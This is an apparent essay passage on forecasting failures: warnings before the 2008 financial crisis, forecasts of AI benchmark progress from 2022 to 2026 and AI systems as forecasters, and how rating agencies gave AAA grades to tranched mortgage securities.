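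If the calm came from better monetary policy, it should last as long as central banks kept that policy up, but if it was luck, it could end at any time. Bernanke gave policy much of the credit. A year earlier Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, had declared that the "central problem of depression-prevention" had "been solved, for all practical purposes", as quoted in MR Online's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" Four Years Later*.

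The statistics were right, but they measured how much growth and inflation moved from quarter to quarter. Debt and leverage can build up for years without affecting either. Calm can even speed up this buildup, because lenders who have seen few losses are willing to lend more. Colander and colleagues cite the economist Barry Eichengreen, who observed that mathematical risk models, which relied on data from quiet periods, encouraged banks to use more leverage. They also mention research from 2008 suggesting that memories of the Great Depression had made investors too cautious.

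### Who gave warning, and of what

Some of the best warnings came from the BIS. In 2002 two of its economists, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had helped predict banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999, as *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) recounts. Borio and William White, the BIS's chief economist, told central bankers at the Jackson Hole conference in 2003 that stable prices did not guarantee a stable financial system. In 2004 Borio added that the growth of markets in tradable securities might make funding crises more likely, although most people thought it made them less likely.

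The Yale economist Robert Shiller warned in 2005 that further rises in share and house prices could lead to large falls and possibly a worldwide recession. He did not think this inevitable and never put a number on the risk, but he considered it much more serious than most people acknowledged. In August 2006 he and Karl Case, with whom he had created a leading index of American house prices, saw a "significant risk of a very bad period".

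Bezemer searched for people who had predicted the crisis. He counted only those who had explained their reasoning, connected a fall in house prices to a recession, made the prediction themselves in public, and given some idea of the timing. Twelve people qualified, including Shiller, Nouriel Roubini of New York University, several investment commentators and a graduate student in Copenhagen.

The list's rule on timing excluded Borio. It also excluded Raghuram Rajan, who had warned in 2005 about bad incentives in finance. Both understood that the system was vulnerable but did not say when it would fail.

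Bezemer argued that the twelve all paid close attention to debt and to how one group's borrowing becomes another's income or wealth. One of them, Wynne Godley of the Levy Economics Institute, did this with a model based on national accounts. If a government runs a deficit of 2 percent of national income and the country runs a trade deficit of 6 percent, its households and firms must together be spending more than they earn, by 4 percent of national income. An official forecast that these gaps will continue therefore implies that private debt will keep growing, even if the forecast doesn't mention debt.

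Godley and his colleagues used this method to criticise the Congressional Budget Office, whose forecast of steady growth could come true only if American households borrowed more and more while house prices fell. In April 2007 they predicted that growth would slow "almost to zero" by 2008. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* cites this forecast as evidence for balance-sheet models. It was much more accurate than the New York Fed's forecast six months later, though still too optimistic.

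Bezemer himself raised the objection that, with so many pessimists making predictions, some were bound to be right. He replied that lucky guessers would have had various reasons for their predictions, while his twelve forecasters shared a way of thinking. That makes it less likely that they guessed at random, but it doesn't show how often people who think this way are wrong. He would have needed to count all their forecasts to find out, and he only looked for correct ones.

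Bezemer's own appendix includes some misses and some very early warnings. Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer, predicted in 2001 that a housing bubble would burst and cause a deep recession. Jakob Madsen, a professor in Copenhagen, said in 2003 that the worst recession since the Second World War was coming. Dean Baker, an economist in Washington, expected the American economy to shrink by 0.7 percent in 2007, but it grew by about 2 percent. Stephen Keen wrote in 2006 that Australia would fall into recession before it brought its debts under control, and that its domestic economy might already be in one. Bezemer took the gloomy official forecasts of early 2009 as support for Keen, but Australia avoided a recession until 2020.

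A bigger false alarm concerned the dollar. In the mid-2000s the United States imported far more than it exported, and foreign lenders, especially Asian central banks, covered the gap by buying dollar assets. Many economists expected these lenders to cut back their buying, which would make the dollar plunge and American interest rates jump. Roubini and Brad Setser warned in early 2005 of such a hard landing by the end of 2006. That crisis never came. When the financial system broke down in 2008, investors rushed to buy American government bonds, and the dollar rose.

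Yet one of the three articles that Palley cited to the Queen as predictions of the crisis argued that this system of foreign lending was unsustainable. The false alarm also weakens the Academy's statement that many people foresaw the crisis, because some people who worried about global imbalances were expecting a different crisis. AI forecasters who make a famous correct prediction deserve the same check of how many of their other predictions came true.

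### How often a boom ends in a crisis

Several officials who managed the crisis said that such events cannot be predicted. The World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* quotes former Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner, who wrote that financial crises "can't be reliably anticipated or preempted", but argues that a panic had been growing more likely for months before Lehman failed. By the summer of 2008, the IMF was predicting that American banks would lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

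Economists cannot settle the question from one crisis, so they have turned to longer records. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor reported in 2012 that when credit grew one standard deviation faster in a year, the probability of a crisis over the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues found almost the same effect in newer data. The effect is real, but it is too small to help a regulator much.

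"Predictable Financial Crises" got a stronger result by looking for credit booms that came with rising asset prices. It uses data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A country was in a "red zone" if business debt and share prices, or household debt and home prices, had both grown unusually fast over three years. Debt growth, measured relative to national income, had to be in the top fifth of the data, and price growth in the top third. After such a boom, the probability of a crisis within three years was about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times.

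The table shows what would have happened if a regulator had treated each red-zone year as a warning. The last row uses lower thresholds for both debt and prices.

| Warning sign | Years with a warning, all countries | Followed by a crisis within three years | False alarms | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business boom | 75 | 34 | 41 (55%) | 30 of 50 |
| Household boom | 114 | 42 | 72 (63%) | 23 of 44 |
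| Either boom | 170 | 61 | 109 (64%) | 18 of 50 |
| Both booms at once | 19 | 15 | 4 (21%) | 37 of 44 |
| Either boom, lower thresholds | 515 | 103 | 412 (80%) | 9 of 50 |

A regulator who acted on either kind of boom would have been wrong nearly two times out of three, and would still have missed more than a third of the crises. But some of the false alarms were only early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the warnings in 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis began in 2007, more than three years later. Greenwood and colleagues also estimated the probability of an American crisis within three years using a model that included booms in other countries. Their estimate rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006.

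These numbers may partly reflect hindsight. The thresholds were set using data from the whole period, including 2008, although the results are similar if the researchers set them using only earlier data or end the analysis before the crisis. The researchers also knew about 2008 when they chose what to measure. The best reply is that Borio and Lowe had already identified the combination of credit and asset prices in 2002. Many of the 50 crises also happened at the same time, in 2007 and 2008, so they provide fewer than 50 separate tests.

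A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose that a crisis would cost 10 percent of a year's output and that a precaution would prevent half the damage. If the probability of a crisis is 40 percent, the precaution is worth up to 2 percent of output. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises. They take the fairly normal growth after false alarms as a hint that such mistakes cost little. But growth after a boom that ended safely doesn't show what it would have cost to restrain the boom. They admit that they have no rigorous estimates of the costs or benefits of acting early.

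Even so, these warnings could have told policymakers that the United States was in danger, years before the crisis.

### How banks entered the models

After the crisis, macroeconomists added banks and panics to their models. In *A Macroeconomic Model with Financial Panics*, Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino (2018) set out to reproduce the sudden collapse of autumn 2008 without a large outside shock, and to explain the preceding credit boom, which they attributed to optimistic beliefs.

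In models of this kind, a run is possible only if a rushed sale would raise less than the banks owe. The bank in the earlier example was vulnerable because it owed $90 and could raise only $80. If it had owed $75, its lenders would have had no reason to run. Bad news that a well-capitalised banking system could absorb may therefore destroy one with more leverage. The models can't predict when lenders will panic, but they show under what conditions a panic could bring the system down.

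Other economists changed their assumptions about what people expect. Greenwood and colleagues cite several models in which people put too much faith in recent gains, borrow too much and are then disappointed. In these models, crises grow out of booms and can be predicted to some extent.

Christiano and colleagues still defend DSGE models, arguing that because the assumptions are explicit, critics can identify what is missing and modellers can add it. The new models with banks support this argument, but they came after a banking crisis had shown what was missing. Colander and colleagues had recommended using several different models, since nobody knows which is right. That offers some protection against the next omission, unless the models all leave out the same thing.

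Central banks have been slower to change, as Bernanke's advice to the Bank of England in 2024 showed.

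## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared since 2022

The record of AI capability forecasts is much shorter than the decades of published errors that economic forecasters can learn from. The first large part of it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts, according to Williams, who wrote about it with the institute.

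They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other subjects, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome for four results in AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

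| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises all came from the same three years of fast progress in language models, so anyone who misjudged that progress was likely to miss several questions at once. Giving a low probability to something that happened isn't always a mistake, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. That defence is harder to make for the 2.3 percent that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold.

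The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general reluctance to believe in progress does not explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

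Experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so their overall accuracy doesn't mean the trend rule would have predicted the AI scores.

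An earlier forecasting tournament had also been wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and they greatly underestimated both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. In that contest, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, so knowing the field has not reliably made predictions more accurate.

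### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute set up a standing panel. Its 339 experts include prominent computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys: answers can shift with the wording of a question, the choice of experts and any number the question mentions. If a panel keeps the same members, researchers can at least see who changes their mind when new evidence arrives.

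One early question put to a forecasting panel concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected the best model to score 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts thought a score of 90 percent or more was likely by then. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, a writer on the panel, had predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts.

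Part of that jump may come from changes to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Forecasts from 2025 and scores from late 2026 therefore don't refer to quite the same test. If one in ten of the old official answers was wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 90 percent.

The panel made a similar error on a benchmark without this problem, the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. In late 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed on 20 December. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of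 15 problems, so each extra solution was worth almost 7 points. Scores on such a small test are noisy, but the forecast was still far off, since the model reached the score expected for 2030 within a few weeks.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had published for an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5.

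The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast therefore allowed only about 18 minutes of further growth by the end of the year. In October, Todd thought his own prediction of 6 hours was on track.

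The median expert also expected models to reach 8 hours in 2030. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes less than one and a half doublings. Superforecasters expected it in 2028. They had predicted slower progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament, so at least some of them seem to have learned from the misses.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematical research. A December 2024 survey covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, Todd reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

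In September 2026 AI seems to have solved another famous open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Ordinary research changed nearly as fast. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

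A researcher whose median forecast was 2054 may still have given a fair chance to 2026, so the median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. The expert panel's answers are more informative. In 2025 its median member gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Even the more confident quarter were forecasting for a deadline 14 years after AI seems to have done this.

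Todd gave a 7 percent chance to such a solution by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a genuinely new idea. That was sensible in 2025, when nobody had seen a model produce such an idea. But because he held this view, even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have led him to expect the solution.

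### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Other forecasters did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. The table compares the median forecasts for the end of the year with the outcomes. The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results appeared around the time the survey began.

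| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
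| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecast for revenue was only about half the true figure, even though such a group might be expected to forecast too high.

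Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as other forecasters, so the good benchmark results don't show that they are right about the next decade. The results show that forecasters could predict a year of benchmark progress reasonably well if they took recent gains seriously.

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI automating the work of programmers and then accelerating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, 12 months of change in the scenario would take about 18 months. With more data in July, they raised the preliminary figure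 to about 75 percent, and Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90 percent.

Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures, including SWE-bench Verified, where it forecast a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and could have reported only the more favourable comparison, but they reported both.

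*AI 2027* also described what its authors considered the single most likely path, and their median dates were later. Like the Bank of England's central forecasts, it was a modal forecast, which can predict progress that is too fast even when the probabilities behind it are reasonable.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their forecasts may be good because they see unreleased models, but still a little too optimistic because promising fast progress attracts investors.

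Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect no large change in output or employment by now. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture, where there are fewer smooth trends to extend. So forecasters have commonly underestimated what models can do and how much customers will pay for it, but not everything about AI.

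### How steady progress produces a surprise

Part of the error may come from how people read percentages. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. The reason is easier to see with odds, the chance that a model solves a problem divided by the chance that it fails. A score of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the score again.

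Suppose steady progress multiplies the odds by four each year. The last column shows what a forecaster would predict by adding the first year's gain of 5.5 points every year.

| Year | Odds | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.31 | 57% | 19% |
| 4 | 5.22 | 84% | 24% |

After three years the forecast is 38 points too low. Progress has kept the same pace throughout, but the forecaster may conclude that it has suddenly accelerated. Near the top of the scale, the forecast is too high instead. A straight line through 25 and 57 percent gives 89 percent for the next year and 121 percent for the year after.

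Real scores rise less regularly. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 41 percent at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 34. Another year at that rate would give 96 percent by the end of 2026, close to what happened. But o3's score of 24 percent is an equally reasonable starting point, and from there the odds little more than doubled in 2025. Another year at that rate would give only 60 percent. Using odds removes one error, but the forecaster must still choose which past period to extrapolate from.

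AI had progressed faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress about halfway between the older and newer trends, and he thinks this choice was a big reason why his early forecasts were too low.

A made-up example shows how far off that can make a forecast. Suppose time horizons doubled every eight months for years and have recently doubled every four. Starting from one hour, the older trend leads to 8 hours after two years and the newer one to 64. A forecaster who compromises on a doubling every six months predicts 16 hours, which is a quarter of the true figure if the newer trend continues.

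The compromise is defensible because in most fields a short burst of unusual growth fades. But if the faster growth continues, it compounds, and the halfway forecast falls far short.

Some forecasters understand compounding and are cautious for other reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of them explains his predictions for driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips. He expects 2.2 percent in 2027 and roughly doubles that each year to reach 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. He worries that an accident could provoke regulators and delay the industry's growth by a year. Regulators can't stop a model from scoring higher on a mathematics test the way they can keep cars off the road, so this kind of caution suits some questions about AI much better than others.

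### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they could serve as a check on human forecasters if they didn't make the same errors. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat the ten best bots in spring 2026 by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that may be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

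de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the leaderboard is public.

Good Judgment, a company known for its superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench are two years old and that the newer models answered entirely different questions. *Not So Fast*, also from Good Judgment, adds that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A model that copies the market may score well without much judgement of its own. Good Judgment competes with these systems, but both points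 are fair. The Metaculus comparison avoids the first problem because people and bots answered the same questions.

The best AI systems forecast ordinary questions at or near the level of the top humans, but they do worse on questions about AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it seems to have solved one within months.

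That single miss is weak evidence, and Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. But it was in the same direction as human forecasters' misses, and there are good reasons to expect that. AI systems learn from what people have written, and some may rely on market prices that people have set. If those people expect AI to slow down, the systems have few other sources for a different forecast. When a superforecaster and an AI system give similarly low forecasts of AI progress, their forecasts should not count as independent evidence.

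AI systems are also weak at conditional questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts he consulted still rated the systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions. Lehman's analysts, by contrast, did well on the conditional question about house prices but were weaker on the ordinary one.

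### Is this a structural blind spot?

Most groups of forecasters, including academic researchers, superforecasters, the public and AI systems, predicted slower progress than occurred. On the expert panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so the error was not confined to one profession. The exceptions came mostly from people who follow AI development closely and expected it to be fast. *AI 2027* and the forecasts of company leaders are examples. Even Epoch's respondents, who forecast benchmark results well, badly underestimated revenue.

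Forecasters also kept making this error when contrary data were available. Forecasts made after earlier surprises are better evidence of this than the tournament, whose participants made their forecasts in 2022 and could not learn from what came later. The contest for 2023 followed a large miss by forecasters in 2021. The panel underestimated coding scores in December 2025, after three years of such misses, and forecasters gave a Millennium proof a 5 percent chance in the summer of 2026. However, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of that year.

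It is harder to show that tools, incentives or organisation caused the errors. One possible cause is the figures that surveys give respondents. The revenue question in the 2025 survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024. Epoch estimates that with fresher data, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion instead of $16 billion. That would have closed about a fifth of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The expert panel had a similar problem with a question about AI at work. It told members that generative AI assisted 2 percent of American work hours, but a later version of the same research put the figure at about 4 percent.

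Another possible explanation is the forecasters' training. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, where things usually stay as they are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that their skills fit long-term questions imperfectly. They routinely expect things to return to normal, which would produce errors in the direction seen here. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by training one group to extend trends in odds and comparing its forecasts with another group's.

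There is little sign of bad incentives, since the tournament rewarded accuracy and its participants had nothing obvious to gain from low numbers. The AI case therefore meets the first two tests for a structural blind spot but only partly meets the third. The case against the Federal Reserve's committee is stronger because reviewers could point to a model that included little of the financial sector and to supervisors who rarely attended its meetings.

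Both groups of forecasters underreacted to new evidence. Consensus forecasts of recessions changed in small steps after the news had turned bad, and AI forecasters adjusted only part of the way to a faster trend. But the two groups made opposite mistakes in using past data. Central bank economists in 2007 relied on two calm decades and would have done better to look further back, as Barro did when he added depressions in other countries to the data. AI forecasters gave too much weight to older data and too little to the last year or two, so looking further back would have made their forecasts worse.

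AI forecasters also find out much sooner whether they were right. Someone who predicts a benchmark score often has an answer within a year, while a central bank may wait decades for another banking crisis. Stockton and Bernanke, reviewing the Bank of England 12 years apart, both found that it failed to learn from its errors. Superforecasters trailed the experts on AI in 2022, but in 2026 they expected eight-hour time horizons two years sooner than the experts did.

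## How rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities

Before the crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to thousands of securities made from subprime mortgages. The agencies earned their fees from companies that wanted high grades, whereas central bank economists and tournament forecasters had little to gain from a wrong answer.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Some ratings also reflect how much investors would lose in a default. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most ratings. On S&P's scale, grades from AAA down to BBB− count as investment grade, and investors call anything lower junk. Small differences in risk separate the better grades. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites Fitch's estimates that 0.19 percent of AAA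 corporate bonds and 3.74 percent of BBB bonds default within ten years.

Regulators had written these opinions into their rules. Many banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold assets with AAA or investment-grade ratings. International rules also let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. Regulators assumed, too, that AAA securities would always be easy to sell. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, later called that assumption a mistake.

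Few companies are safe enough to earn a AAA rating. Less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues had one, compared with about 60 percent of structured products, the securities that banks make by pooling and tranching.

### How risky loans can make a safe security

For example, a bank could pool two $1 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and sell two tranches of $1 each. If a loan in default pays nothing, the junior tranche loses its money when either loan defaults, and the senior tranche loses its money only when both do.

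The safety of the senior tranche depends on correlation, the tendency of the loans to default together. If the loans are independent, both default 1 percent of the time, which is 10 percent of 10 percent. If they always default together, the senior tranche is no safer than a single loan. For a correlation r between 0 and 1, the probability that both default is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses |
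|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

The average number of defaults is the same in every row, so an agency could know exactly how often such loans default and still not know whether the senior tranche deserved a high grade. Agencies could rate corporate bonds by judging each company separately, but to rate a mortgage pool they had to estimate the correlation between defaults.

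Defaults during a housing boom are a poor guide to how likely borrowers are to default together. While prices are rising, borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance, so the few defaults seem to have unrelated, personal causes. When prices fall across the country, all of these borrowers lose those options at once.

Tranching also magnifies mistakes about the loans themselves. If each loan's true chance of default is 20 percent instead of 10, each loan is twice as risky. But the chance that two independent loans both default is 4 percent instead of 1, so the senior tranche is four times as risky.

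### Pooling the tranches again

If the loans are independent, the junior tranche in this example loses its money 19 percent of the time. A bank can pool two such junior tranches from separate pairs of loans and divide the pool into new senior and junior tranches. The new senior tranche loses money only if both of the original junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6 percent of the time. On paper, half of the pooled junior debt is now safer than the original loans.

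Coval and colleagues simulated this on a more realistic scale. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default within five years, and the correlation within a pool was 0.2. In each pool, a middle tranche absorbed losses between 6 and 12 percent, and a senior tranche absorbed anything beyond that. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. The table shows the grades, without plus and minus signs, that the tranches would deserve if the bonds were riskier than expected.

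| Bonds' chance of default | Original middle tranche | Original senior tranche | Re-pooled middle tranche | Re-pooled senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (expected) | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |

At a default rate of 7.5 percent, the bonds would stay within the BB grade, but the re-pooled middle tranche would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10 percent, the re-pooled middle tranche would lose half its expected payment, while the original senior tranche would lose about 0.01 percent. The re-pooled senior tranche would keep its AAA rating at 10 percent but fall to B at 12.5 percent, so an analyst who tested it only against a doubling of defaults would have missed the problem.

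This simulation understated the risk of the re-pooled tranches because it assumed that bonds in different pools defaulted independently, whereas real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices. Re-pooling had also become common, with CDOs backed by other structured securities growing from 2.6 percent of the market in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

Ratings also left out when a security was likely to fail. A company can go bankrupt in a good year through bad management, but the senior tranche of a large pool fails only when a great many borrowers default together, which usually means the whole economy is in trouble. Coval and colleagues therefore compare these tranches to catastrophe bonds, with a severe recession as the catastrophe. A bank that owned a hundred such tranches might look well diversified, but they would tend to fail together, and at the same time as those held by other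 investors.

### From AAA to junk

In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities. On 10 July it announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime securities, and Moody's downgraded 399 the same day. Thousands of downgrades followed. These figures come from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations based on subpoenaed documents from both agencies.

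By February 2010 the agencies had downgraded 93 percent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 to junk, along with 91 percent of those issued in 2007 but only 11 percent of those issued in 2004. Securities backed by prime mortgages, which are loans to people with good credit, did little better in the worst years. The agencies downgraded 92 percent of the 2007 AAA securities backed by fixed-rate prime mortgages to junk.

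Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that the Inquiry Commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The Senate subcommittee suggested that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other event, were the immediate trigger of the crisis. S&P replied that the downgrades reflected the collapse in credit quality and did not cause it, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. S&P has a point, since 22 subprime lenders had closed by late February 2007, months before the July downgrades. But the downgrades also did damage of their own, because rules that tied investors to ratings forced some investors to sell.

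A security can be downgraded to junk without causing its investors a loss. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed the payments on these securities until 2013. By then, AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime ones had lost less. These losses were high for AAA securities but much smaller than the downgrades suggest.

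The re-pooled securities did far worse. Of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage-related CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk ratings by mid-2008. The simulation showed the same pattern, with the original senior tranches holding up fairly well and the re-pooled ones failing badly.

### Short data and weak models

The agencies had little data to build their models on. Subprime lending hardly existed before 1998, and house prices had risen almost everywhere since then. A former Moody's manager compared the task to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of Antarctic weather data. Moody's had no model for subprime pools until December 2006. Before that, it compared each new pool with ones it had already rated, so any mistake in the old ratings carried over to the new ones.

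In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices did not rise. According to the firm's account of the call, quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch said its model assumed house prices would rise steadily and would start to break down if they stayed flat for long. Fitch added that if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

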